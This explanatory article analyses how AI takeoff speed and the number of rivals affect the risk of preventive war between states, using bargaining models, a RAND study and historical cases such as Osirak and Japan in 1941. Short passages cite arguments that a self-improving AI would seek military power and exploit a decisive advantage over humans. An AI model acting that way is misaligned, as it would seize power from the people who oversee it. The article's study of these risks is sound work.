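# Military AI arms races during an AI takeoff: how takeoff speed and the number of rivals affect the risk of catastrophic war

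## What is an AI takeoff, and why might it lead to war?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, largely because AI systems take over the work of AI research. Researchers disagree about whether one will happen and how long it would last. If it does happen, weapons technology will probably advance faster, as will other technology, and one state could outgrow its rivals in less time than governments usually need to build a warship or negotiate a treaty. Analysts since Thucydides have treated uneven growth between states as a cause of war, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, and a takeoff would be an extreme case of such growth.

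Two thresholds frame the period. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all of them. What might carry AI quickly from AGI to superintelligence is feedback. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives his model as a ratio:

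rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of work going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much work a given improvement takes. While humans do the research, optimisation power grows only as fast as companies can hire and spend. Once AI does the research, each improvement adds to the optimisation power behind the next one, and progress accelerates for as long as optimisation power grows faster than recalcitrance. Writers call a rapid version of this an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think the current role of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of one. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything.

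### How fast is fast?

Takeoff speed is how long a takeoff lasts, and writers define fast and slow differently. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, count days to months as fast and years or decades as slow. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Bostrom counts minutes to days as fast, months or years as moderate, and decades or centuries as slow. A nine-month takeoff is therefore fast to Cotton-Barratt and Ord but moderate to Bostrom. A workable compromise is to call a takeoff fast if it lasts days to weeks, moderate if it lasts months to a few years, and slow if it lasts many years. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth instead of duration. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about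 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff in his sense would involve far faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

For an army, the differences are easiest to see by asking what it could build in the time.

If a takeoff lasted two weeks, militaries would end it with the same tanks, crews and missiles they had at the start. Any new weapons that a superintelligence designed would come later. But one laboratory might already have software that can find flaws in a rival's command networks, or plan a campaign better than any general staff, before the rival's leaders have received a briefing.

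In eighteen months, a military could retrain units, install new software on its existing drones and redirect factories that are already running, but it could not design and build a new class of submarine. Foreign intelligence services would probably notice that something was happening, and their governments would have some time to discuss it.

Even a takeoff of ten years or more could be hard to manage, because weapons programmes are slow too. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. The ten years to 2040 would then bring a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate. The United States plans twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them first deployed, submarine detection would be fifty years beyond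 the level that planners would have expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

### A lead that nobody can answer

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, whatever they do. Bostrom brought the term into the AI debate, with complete world domination as the standard. The usual test case is the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading group post, one participant suggested that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities and built more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that the bombers would have had to get past a good air force. The dispute can't be settled, but it suggests that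 the standard is so high that even a monopoly on atomic bombs may not have met it.

The chance that at least one actor reaches that threshold depends partly on how many are trying. The situation is usually called a monopoly when one actor has leading AI capabilities, bipolar when two do, and multipolar when three or more do. The actors may be states, companies or, in some scenarios, AI systems.

### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

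A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and a pre-emptive attack because it believes the rival is about to strike. Different things calm these two fears. For example, if the rival stands down its bombers, that will reassure a government that expects an attack tonight, but not one that worries about what the rival will be able to do in three years.

Writing on AI often uses "pre-emptive" for both pre-emptive and preventive war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay, warns of "a pre-emptive war to prevent an adversary reaching ASI" (artificial superintelligence), which on the standard definition is a preventive war. Pruet and colleagues use both words within a few paragraphs for what looks like the same act, the trailing state crippling the leader's AI. The confusion is partly understandable, because in a fast takeoff a rival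 may be only ten days from becoming unbeatable, which is almost as urgent a problem as a rival fuelling missiles.

### Why rational states fight

Most writers on AI and war borrow their theory from the political scientist James Fearon (1995). His *Rationalist Explanations for War* starts from the puzzle that states fight even though war is destructive, and both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war produces. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives the example of a strong state with an 80% chance of beating a weak one. The weak state can hand over about 80% of what is at stake, and both sides keep what the war would have destroyed.

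An explanation of a war therefore has to show what prevented a bargain. It is not enough to say that one side wanted territory, or that no world government stood in the way. Fearon argues that the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, may well account for arms races but does not by itself explain why frightened states don't then negotiate. He finds three causes that can explain this failure to bargain, though he thinks only two of them matter much.

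One is the commitment problem. A rising power has good reason to promise restraint while it is weak, to avoid being attacked. But once it is strong, it will have good reason to demand more, and nobody can hold it to its promise. The declining power can foresee this and may prefer to fight while its odds are good. Fearon argues that this inability to commit, rather than the growth itself, makes preventive war rational. He considers such motives common and quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

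Pre-emptive war also involves a commitment problem. Fearon pictures two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. Repeated dealings often teach rivals to cooperate, but they don't help here because the dealings end once one gunslinger is shot. Fearon doubts that this logic often causes wars by itself. He notes that even in July 1914, leaders who believed strongly in striking first did not reason this way, and that their belief only left fewer settlements that both sides would accept.

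Private information is the second cause. States know things about their own strength and resolve that others do not, and they have reasons to bluff. In 1903 Japan repeatedly offered Russia a compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but the Tsar's government refused because it thought Japan was too weak to dare attack. Japan knew this was wrong, because it had good intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own army. It could not use this knowledge in the negotiations, since the Russians would not have believed a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made it less likely to win. The two countries went to war in 1904.

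The last cause is an issue that states cannot divide, such as which prince sits on a throne. Fearon finds this less convincing, because states can usually pay each other off, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible issues are really commitment problems. Drawing lots would be better for both sides than fighting, but only if the loser could be trusted to accept the result.

### What a takeoff does to each cause

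In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) considers how very rapid change would affect each item on this list. He begins with someone who thinks AI is as likely to cut the risk of nuclear war tenfold as to raise it tenfold. This person should expect roughly five times the present risk, because the average of a tenth and ten is about five.

An AI takeoff would do the most damage to states' ability to make credible promises. States keep many of their promises today because they will deal with each other again and can punish cheating. A state that began a nuclear war, for example, would face retaliation from the other side's second-strike forces, the nuclear forces that would survive an attack and could still hit back. An actor that got far enough ahead, perhaps with technologies unknown to its rivals, might be able to prevent any punishment. Expecting this, a state that is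 falling behind may conclude that war now is its best remaining option. Cotton-Barratt adds that if new weapons favoured the attacker, even a clear leader might strike to stop a rival from developing something dangerous. And if everyone expected a technology that could destroy second-strike forces, states might have an incentive to start a war before that technology existed.

All of this depends on the leader escaping punishment. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates a more than 50% chance that a country that develops superintelligence alone would then gain a decisive strategic advantage, but this is one writer's judgement and isn't based on a model. A state that thought the chance was 5% would see a much weaker case for war.

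Faster change also creates more secrets, and more valuable ones. A government might believe it has a winning technology but be unable to demonstrate it on a small scale without teaching its adversary how to respond. Or it might wrongly fear that a rival's research is about to get too far ahead to catch. AI is hard to measure in any case, because satellites can find data centres and give some idea of their capacity but cannot show which algorithms are running inside. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. Well-placed spies would reduce the uncertainty, but a government that learned exactly how far ahead its rival was might not be reassured.

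Cotton-Barratt agrees with Fearon that indivisible issues rarely drive wars. But he can imagine new ones, for instance if one side vehemently opposed anyone building powerful AI while another was building it, or if states disagreed about creating AI systems that could suffer.

He then turns to causes that Fearon mentioned but set aside. Leaders make mistakes, and they would make more under stress, with technology they barely understood and no similar episode to learn from. They might start a war because they wrongly believed they were in a situation where war is rational. Leaders may also want things their people do not. A dictator who expects AI to keep him in power without human supporters has less reason to avoid a war that everyone else would hate, and if events move quickly enough, even an elected leader may stop expecting the next election to matter much. National pride can rule out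 agreements that might avert a war, such as giving some sovereignty to an international body.

Cotton-Barratt draws two distinct risks from this. The first, which he calls fundamental instability, is that no peaceful arrangement exists that every party has an interest in keeping. Even calm, well-informed leaders would end up fighting, because one side is about to become unstoppable and cannot make binding commitments. The second, failure to navigate, is that a workable peace exists but leaders do not reach it in time, because they misread the situation, hold out for a better deal or cannot build trust in an arrangement without precedent. He thinks it is easier to see what would help with the second risk, starting with making sure that leaders understand their situation.

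Cotton-Barratt links fundamental instability to the rational causes of war and failure to navigate to the irrational ones, but the fit is imperfect. When two rational states fight over private information, a bargain they would both accept exists but they cannot find it, which looks much more like failure to navigate. The commitment problem is the part of Fearon's theory that corresponds to fundamental instability, the darker possibility. The essay is theoretical and gives no estimate of how likely either outcome is. Cotton-Barratt says he cannot tell whether nuclear war, misaligned AI or permanent totalitarian rule is the biggest danger of a takeoff.

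### Where the idea came from

The worry predates the AI systems that made it topical. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) addressed the claim that regulation of advanced AI must fail because jurisdictions compete, just as efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had failed, and examined how intelligent software differs from nuclear technology. A paper on arms races by Shulman and Armstrong (2011) starts from the idea that AI able to replace people in almost every field, including AI research, would greatly accelerate technological progress.

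Most of the vocabulary in this discussion comes from Bostrom's 2014 book. The book also discusses the atomic monopoly, when Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann called for preventive war and the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch plan, which Stalin rejected. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* summarises the book's argument that many of the things that stop humans from exploiting a decisive advantage would not stop an AI. For example, people are reluctant to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger argued in a 2019 chapter that a self-improving AI would have its own reasons to acquire military power.

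International relations scholars wrote about AI and war, but Rendall and colleagues find that they concentrated overwhelmingly on narrow AI, which does one kind of job. That changed in 2025. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. In September, RAND published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection produced with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Its contributors debate whether the greatest risk lies in the ambiguous years before AGI or in the race itself. For their 2026 paper, Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures, none of whom felt able to predict how AI would affect international security.

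Fearon's own contribution to the RAND collection is sceptical. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, the lagging state in his theory has much less to fear. Rendall and colleagues also have doubts about preventive war. They think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a state would be most likely to take such a risk again if it could see that its rival's AI was already in an intelligence explosion.

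## When would a state attack over AI, and would the leader or the laggard strike first?

A state attacks a growing rival only if it expects to lose so much, so soon, that the rival could not compensate it, and thinks war would be better than the loss. Fearon and Powell built formal models of this choice. A simplified version shows how large a shift in power would have to be to prompt an attack, and why a state that already has AGI might be more tempted to attack than one that is falling behind.

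### How large a shift is too large?

The commitment problem is harder to solve when the shift in power is larger and faster. In Powell's account, a growing state can prevent an attack only by promising its stronger opponent at least as much as the opponent could take by force. If the shift is large and rapid enough, the growing state is certain to want to break that promise later.

Suppose that two states, a riser and a decliner, divide a good worth 1 in every round, for ever. The good might be territory, trade or influence. In each round they can agree on a split, or they can fight a single war whose winner keeps the whole good from then on. Four quantities matter:

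- p is the riser's chance of winning a war now.
- D is how much p will have grown by the next round, after which it stays put.
- c is what a war costs the decliner, as a share of the good in every round.
- d is the discount factor, the value today of one unit that arrives a round later.

One unit in every round is worth 1/(1 − d) today. A decliner that fights now can therefore expect

(1 − p − c)/(1 − d)

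If it waits, the most the riser can offer is the whole good for this round, which is worth 1. From the next round on, the riser will offer only just enough to prevent a war, and that amount will reflect the new odds. So the decliner attacks when

(1 − p − c)/(1 − d) > 1 + d(1 − p − D − c)/(1 − d)

which simplifies to

dD > (1 − d)(p + c)

Dividing both sides by 1 − d makes this easier to interpret. The left side becomes dD/(1 − d), today's value of everything the decliner will lose because its threats have weakened. The right side becomes p + c, the most the riser can add to the decliner's share this round, because the total is 1 and the decliner could already claim 1 − p − c by threatening war. War occurs when the loss is larger than this maximum concession.

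Suppose d = 0.9, p = 0.4 and c = 0.2 (invented numbers, not Fearon's or Powell's). The good is then worth 10 in total, and the decliner attacks if it expects p to grow by more than about 0.067 in one round (0.1 × 0.6 / 0.9).

Now suppose p will jump from 0.4 to 0.8 in a single round. War today is worth 4 to the decliner. Waiting is worth 1, because the decliner can get the whole good once, but after that both its threat to fight and its share are worth nothing. To keep the peace, the riser would have to hand over 4 immediately, but it only has 1.

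If the same growth takes ten rounds, p rises by 0.04 each round and there is no war. The riser can satisfy the decliner with 0.76 of the good in the first round and slightly less each round after that, down to 0.40 in the tenth. The decliner ends up just as weak as in the sudden case, but it never does better by attacking than by accepting the riser's offer.

The decliner doesn't have to be certain that the jump is coming. D scales with the probability it assigns to the jump, and with these numbers a one-in-six chance is enough to bring the expected shift up to the threshold. This makes the decliner's beliefs very important. In RAND's collection on the AGI race, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that for deterrence and stability, the real rate of progress matters less than what leaders believe about it. He didn't expect AGI before the 2030s and assumed economies and armed forces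 would need more than a few years after that to absorb it. Leaders who agreed with him would base their decision on something closer to the ten-round case, while those who expected an intelligence explosion next spring would base theirs on the jump, even if they were wrong.

Mueller's earlier paper, *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), notes that uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how big or how near the danger is. The simple model misses the second effect because its declining state gains nothing by waiting for better information. Real governments often wait, which is sensible as long as the information will arrive before the shift in power.

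### When war costs more than losing

So far, fighting has never been worth less than nothing to the decliner. If war is more damaging, fighting after the riser has grown might be worse for the decliner than getting no share at all, in which case it would accept no share. Waiting is then worth at least 1, the amount the decliner can get this round, however large the shift in power.

With d = 0.9 and p = 0.4, the decliner won't attack if the cost of war, c, is at least 0.5 and the riser offers it the whole good for one round. If c is 0.6, war is worth nothing to the decliner even today, so it won't attack even if the riser offers nothing.

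The exception is a decliner that expects something worse than getting nothing. Let c = 0.7, so that war today is worth −1. Suppose the decliner expects the riser, once strong, to overthrow its government and occupy its territory, leaving it with a payoff of −0.4 in every round from then on. The discounted total is −4 when the occupation begins. Fighting back at that point would be worth −5, so the decliner would submit. Waiting is therefore worth 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −2.6 today, which is worse than going to war now at −1.

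The declining state would need to be fairly sure it would be occupied, though. If it saw a 50% chance of occupation and otherwise expected to be left alone with nothing, waiting would be worth −0.8 and it would still not attack. It would attack only if it put the chance of occupation above about 56%. A government convinced that its rival intends to destroy it will therefore accept costs that would deter one that merely expects to lose influence.

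If a war would cost more than 3.2 times the value of what is in dispute, the declining state waits no matter what it fears, as long as it could still fight in the next round. Delaying a disaster of that size is worth more to it than having better odds now. A nuclear war could easily cost a country that much, so the fear of retaliation should restrain a lagging nuclear power too, unless it thinks its own weapons are about to become useless.

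### What the simple model leaves out

A rising state can normally offer a declining one land, money or trade. In a dispute over AI, the declining state would probably ask for advanced chips, access to the leading models or limits on how fast its rival trains new ones. Any of these would also change the future balance of power. Powell treats bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power as a separate commitment problem, because each concession makes it easier for the other side to demand the next. A government that handed over its best model might be unable to refuse later demands.

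Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. A state may decide that removing a threat once is cheaper than deterring it forever. Suppose war would make two equal states each lose 0.2 of the good per round, and the winner could disarm afterwards. If each had to spend more than 0.2 of the good on arms in every round of peace, they would have less to share in peace than they could jointly expect from war, and no division could satisfy them both. A sufficiently expensive AI race could in principle have this effect even if neither side pulled ahead.

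The model does not explain what causes the shift in power. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* discusses the work of the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that most shifts large and rapid enough to be dangerous result from deliberate investment in arms. If a rival can see the investment, it can threaten to attack, which gives the investor a reason to stop. If the investment is hidden, the investor may hope to reveal its new strength only when it is too late to prevent. The rival, knowing this, may strike on weak evidence, and may hit a state that was not arming. This argument fits AI well, because a rival can learn little from satellite pictures of a data centre.

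Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard account never explains how fighting solves the commitment problem. The simple model avoids this problem by assuming that whoever wins the war wins permanently. But a rival whose laboratory was bombed would still have its engineers, most of its industry and a new grievance, and it could start again. If a war only delays the shift in power, the declining state should value it much less than the formula implies.

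### The RAND study

The fullest application of this theory to AI is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025). They built a framework of variables to examine how AGI, if it arrives, would affect the risk of preventive war, and used three scenarios to explore how preventive pressure might lead to war. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than a war to prevent such a monopoly.

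Jack Clark, in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by the co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the four variables from a later version of the study:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power
- how effective the different preventive strategies are
- what those strategies cost
- whether leaders see conflict with the rival as inevitable, including the rival making excessive demands once it is stronger

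Three of these have rough counterparts in the bargaining model. The expected shift is D, the costs are c, and inevitability plays the same role as the decliner's fear of occupation. The simple model leaves out effectiveness because it assumes that a victory is permanent. Effectiveness may be the most important of the four for AI, because nobody knows whether an attack could stop a determined state's AI programme for long.

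The study finds that an attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first. Even then, they would have to believe they could use force without setting off a general war that "could guarantee the same fate". If they believed all of this, according to the study, "they might roll the iron dice". The number of conditions helps to explain the low estimate.

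Clark takes the findings to mean that war over AI depends largely on whether leaders are convinced that AI is as powerful as its builders expect. This puts government advisers in a dilemma, because explaining to a president how transformative AGI could be may also make a preventive attack more likely. Clark's summary also emphasizes how quickly AI spreads through a country's economy and armed forces. If it spreads slowly, the laggard has time to catch up and less reason to panic.

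*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* is more pessimistic than the RAND study, and sees a significant risk of war before any state has superintelligence. They disagree partly because they make different assumptions about what the laggard knows. The essay assumes the laggard knows that its rival is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In the RAND study, this is only one of the beliefs the laggard's leaders might hold, and leaders who hold it still have to find an attack that would work without getting their own country destroyed.

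### Why the holder of a monopoly might be more dangerous

In the model, the state more likely to attack is the "decliner", meaning the one whose relative position is about to get worse. This can be the stronger state, even one that is far ahead. A country that alone has AGI becomes a decliner as soon as a rival gets close.

The table compares two declining states, again with invented numbers and d = 0.9. The laggard faces a rival that is about to reach AGI. The monopolist already has AGI, but its rival is about to catch up. In both cases, the rival's chance of winning a war will rise by 0.4 in one round.

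| | Laggard | Monopolist |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's chance of winning now | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Rival's chance of winning next round | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Smallest shift that brings an attack, if c = 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.033 |
| Value of war now, if c = 0.2 | 4 | 7 |
| Best value of waiting, if c = 0.2 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Cost of war above which it won't attack | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The monopolist expects much more from waiting, but it would also probably win a war, so a smaller shift provokes it and it will accept greater losses. Both states attack if the losses from war are 0.3, but only the monopolist does if they are 0.7. If they exceed 0.8, as they surely would in a war between nuclear powers, neither attacks unless it fears an outcome worse than a share of zero. These results match both parts of the RAND finding, although the numbers are not from the study.

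Several factors outside the model also suggest that the leader is more likely to strike first. The monopolist already has AGI and knows that it works, while the laggard has to act on a forecast. If policymakers dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, as Rendall and colleagues expect, their disbelief protects the leader from attack more than it protects a later challenger. The monopolist might also use its AI to plan the attack, find weak points in the rival's computer networks and limit the damage from retaliation. That would lower c and make a success more likely to last.

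The argument's weak point is how long the advantage of being first lasts. If it lasts, the laggard has good reason to fear being shut out permanently, but the monopolist has less to fear, because a rival that arrives a year later will still be a year behind. If it is short-lived, the monopolist has something to lose, but the laggard can wait. The two states are therefore unlikely to be equally tempted to attack. A monopolist has the strongest reason to attack if it believes that removing its nearest challenger would make its lead permanent and that the lead would otherwise vanish.

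A laggard can also be harder to deter with some threats. If one state destroys another's data centres, the obvious reply is to destroy the attacker's in return. Mueller points out that a state losing the race might happily accept this exchange, as a chess player would give up a rook to take a queen. So to deter a laggard, a leader probably has to threaten something other than the laggard's AI industry. Threatening data centres should work better against a monopolist, which is trying to protect its AI.

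### The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States once had a monopoly on nuclear weapons and did not attack the Soviet Union. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann argued for preventive war, and some American officers agreed, but President Truman's government never adopted the idea.

One reason is that the monopoly was less useful than it sounds. The United States had about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, thirteen a year later and around fifty in 1948. In May 1949 a military committee under the air force general Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned attack on seventy Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, and would not stop the Soviet army from advancing quickly into Western Europe. In the model, p was higher than a monopoly would suggest, and c included the loss of the allies that the United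 States wanted to protect.

American leaders also thought they had more time. The intelligence agencies considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, before the shift looked urgent to American leaders. In April 1950 NSC-68, a long review of American strategy, considered preventive war and rejected it, partly because its drafters doubted it would succeed and partly because they thought many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

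A government could misjudge a rival's AI programme just as badly, and underestimating the rival's progress would keep it from launching a preventive war. But an AGI monopoly would differ from the atomic one because an AGI might help with all the parts of an attack that the Harmon committee found wanting, whereas atomic bombs did not help anyone design better bombers or find Soviet factories. The AGI's owner could grow more capable of attacking while the rival was catching up. The moral objection would also be weaker if the attack were a computer intrusion that killed nobody.

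### China's bomb, 1963 to 1964

By the early 1960s the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons, and China was about to test its first. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the American debate over whether to stop China from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000–01). President Kennedy took the prospect of a Chinese bomb very seriously, and in July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials then studied air strikes, sabotage and a raid by Chinese Nationalist forces from Taiwan.

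The government held back mostly because of its estimate of D. In a State Department study, Robert Johnson concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia enough to justify the risks of an attack, since China would still have every reason to fear American retaliation. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed not to recommend an unprovoked American strike, but said they would look closely at attacking the nuclear sites if the two countries were already fighting for some other reason. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

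In this case, a powerful state decided that it could live with one more nuclear rival. American or Chinese leaders would probably make the same decision about a rival's AGI if they saw it as unwelcome but no threat to the existing order. But China's first bombs could not reach the United States and did not help China build the next ones faster. The case for attacking an AI programme rests on the belief that a small lead would speed up further progress and so keep growing. Robert Johnson's reassuring calculations would not apply to a rival whose strength might double before officials finished their study.

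The advisers' reservation about a war with other causes is perhaps the most relevant to AI. Mueller similarly argues that if China and the United States went to war over Taiwan, either might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or to gain leverage, even though AI had not caused the war. Iran has already attacked data centres in this way, bombing Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during its conflict with the United States. Rendall and colleagues add that much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so an AI race would itself make a crisis there more likely to lead to war.

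### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, shortly before it was due to begin operating. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed that Iraq would use the reactor to make a bomb and that Saddam Hussein would use the bomb on Israel.

All four of the RAND variables favoured an attack. Israel feared an enormous shift in power, and the target was a single building that one air raid could destroy. An attack carried little risk because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already fighting Iran. Begin also thought that conflict was inevitable. Israel was widely believed to have the only nuclear weapons in the region, so this was an attack by a monopolist on a challenger, which Burdette and Demelash consider relatively more likely.

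Whether Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor worked is disputed. Israel's defenders point out that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) argues that Iraq's nuclear effort had lacked direction before the raid, and that the raid led Saddam to start a determined and secret weapons programme, which was well advanced by the Gulf War in 1991. On that account, the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb at most, and it gave Iraq a stronger reason to want one.

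In the model's first example, the jump in the riser's strength lowers the decliner's payoff by 0.4 in every later round. A raid that delayed the jump by five rounds would prevent only about 41% of the total loss (1 − 0.9⁵), and the raid itself would also lower the decliner's payoff. Delay might be worth far more in a race. If an attacker six months behind set its rival back by a year, it would be six months ahead, and that might be enough if being first is decisive.

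An AI programme would be much harder to hit than Osirak. Mueller lists chip factories, data centres, power stations, the models themselves and the people who build them, and an attacker might have to damage many of these at once. Copies of a model's trained parameters could survive on a hard drive in another city. The two leading AI countries also have nuclear weapons, and Iraq had none. But some attacks on AI would need only a few skilled intruders, whereas the Osirak raid took bombers. Mueller notes that when an attack takes very little to carry out, a state has little reason not to try it, even if it will almost certainly fail. Sabotage short of war is therefore easier to imagine than an air raid.

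### Japan, 1941

The stronger state was the one considering an attack in all three cases, so they provide little evidence about laggards. Mueller's example of a desperate laggard is Japan in 1941. The United States had begun a huge naval building programme, and Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of the American fleet's size to about 30% by 1944. An American oil embargo was also draining Japan's reserves. Many of Japan's leaders knew they would probably lose a long war, but they attacked because the peace on offer looked worse and their chances were only going to shrink. Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel much the same.

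Unlike Japan's leaders, Chinese leaders would be weighing a nuclear war. They could also copy American research instead of attacking, an option Japan did not have when it needed oil. Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies reach AGI first, using espionage to collect the results, and counting on being better at putting the technology to work. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI that belonged to a private laboratory. A government that thought this way would have little reason to bomb American data centres, because this would destroy the research it hoped to copy.

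## Is a fast takeoff more dangerous than a slow one?

A state that is behind in AI might copy the leader's AI, negotiate, build defences or attack, but it has to finish before the leader becomes unbeatable. Takeoffs can therefore be compared by whether they leave the lagging state enough time to notice what is happening, decide what to do and do it. An attack may be most likely in takeoffs of middling length, where the lagging state has just enough time to use force and too little to try much else.

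### Notice, decide, act

Suppose the leader in AI gains a decisive advantage on the last day of its takeoff. Suppose also that a rival government needs one month to detect the takeoff, two months to decide on a response and one week to strike. On these invented figures, the rival would complete its attack 14 weeks after the takeoff began.

| Length of takeoff | Time to spare after the attack | Complete responses that fit |
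|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | None (12 weeks too late) | 0 |
| Six months | 12 weeks | 1 |
| Five years | About 4 years 9 months | 18 |

In the two-week takeoff, the leader becomes unbeatable before the rival detects anything, so quicker decisions would not help. In the six-month takeoff, the rival can attack in time, but it does not have time to try something else first and see whether it works. A rival with five years could try talks, then espionage, then a crash programme of its own, and would still have time for a war if all of them failed.

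The result in the middle row is sensitive to the assumptions. The attack would come a week too late if the advantage became decisive halfway through the six months, and it would also come too late if detection took four months instead of one. If a government had a plan ready and could decide in a week, it could strike after about six weeks, with 20 weeks to spare.

### Why the danger may peak in the middle

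A very fast, unexpected takeoff would probably not cause a war while it was under way, because nobody would have time to start one. But it might cause a different kind of disaster by leaving the rivals at the leader's mercy.

If governments did expect a fast takeoff, the danger would come earlier. A government that believed a takeoff would last two weeks, and needed 14 weeks to respond, would have to begin at least 12 weeks before the takeoff did. At that point its spies could find data centres, hiring sprees and rising test scores, but these might look much the same if the takeoff were still years away, so the government would have to attack on the basis of a forecast. The claim that danger peaks at moderate takeoff speeds therefore holds only for the takeoff itself. Once the months beforehand are included, a fast takeoff that everyone expects could be at least as dangerous as a moderate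 one.

A slow takeoff gives states time to adapt and, as in the earlier ten-round example, may keep each shift in power too small to be worth a war. But it also prolongs the rivalry. If a six-month takeoff carried a 10% chance of war, a five-year takeoff would carry about the same total risk at only 2% a year (1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%). The slow takeoff is therefore safer only if its yearly risk is less than about a tenth of the fast takeoff's. That seems plausible for five years of gradual change, but much less plausible for thirty years of recurring crises.

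Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reaches a similar view of medium-speed takeoffs for different reasons. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney asks whether China would act if the United States were about to build superintelligence alone. China may be caught by surprise if the takeoff is too fast, and if it is too slow, the United States may never get far enough ahead to threaten China. A takeoff lasting months to years probably leaves China time to notice and respond, because even an intelligence explosion would build up gradually at first, as AI took over more of the research.

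Delaney puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power at about 70%, and gives three reasons why it might not expect this. More influential figures in China than in America seem sceptical that today's language models can grow into superintelligence, so China might be watching the wrong thing. Even with good espionage, China might learn what American laboratories had built but not how it would affect the balance of power. A large algorithmic breakthrough could also produce a sudden jump, although Delaney would find this surprising after years of fairly steady progress.

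Delaney is mainly interested in whether China could deter the United States, and having months to respond would help China do so. That time would also make a real attack feasible. Whether it would make the world safer depends on how the United States reacted to China's threat and on whether China's leaders could recognise when to make it. Delaney notes that even AI systems speeding up their own development would not give those leaders a clear threshold to watch for.

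### Laboratories and factories

The calculation so far assumes that the lead becomes decisive when the takeoff ends. But a takeoff is a change in software, and most weapons have to be manufactured. If the leader needed a year after a two-week takeoff to build the weapons its AI had designed, the rival would have 40 weeks to spare instead of being 12 weeks late, so the fastest takeoff in the table would be a moderate one for the rival.

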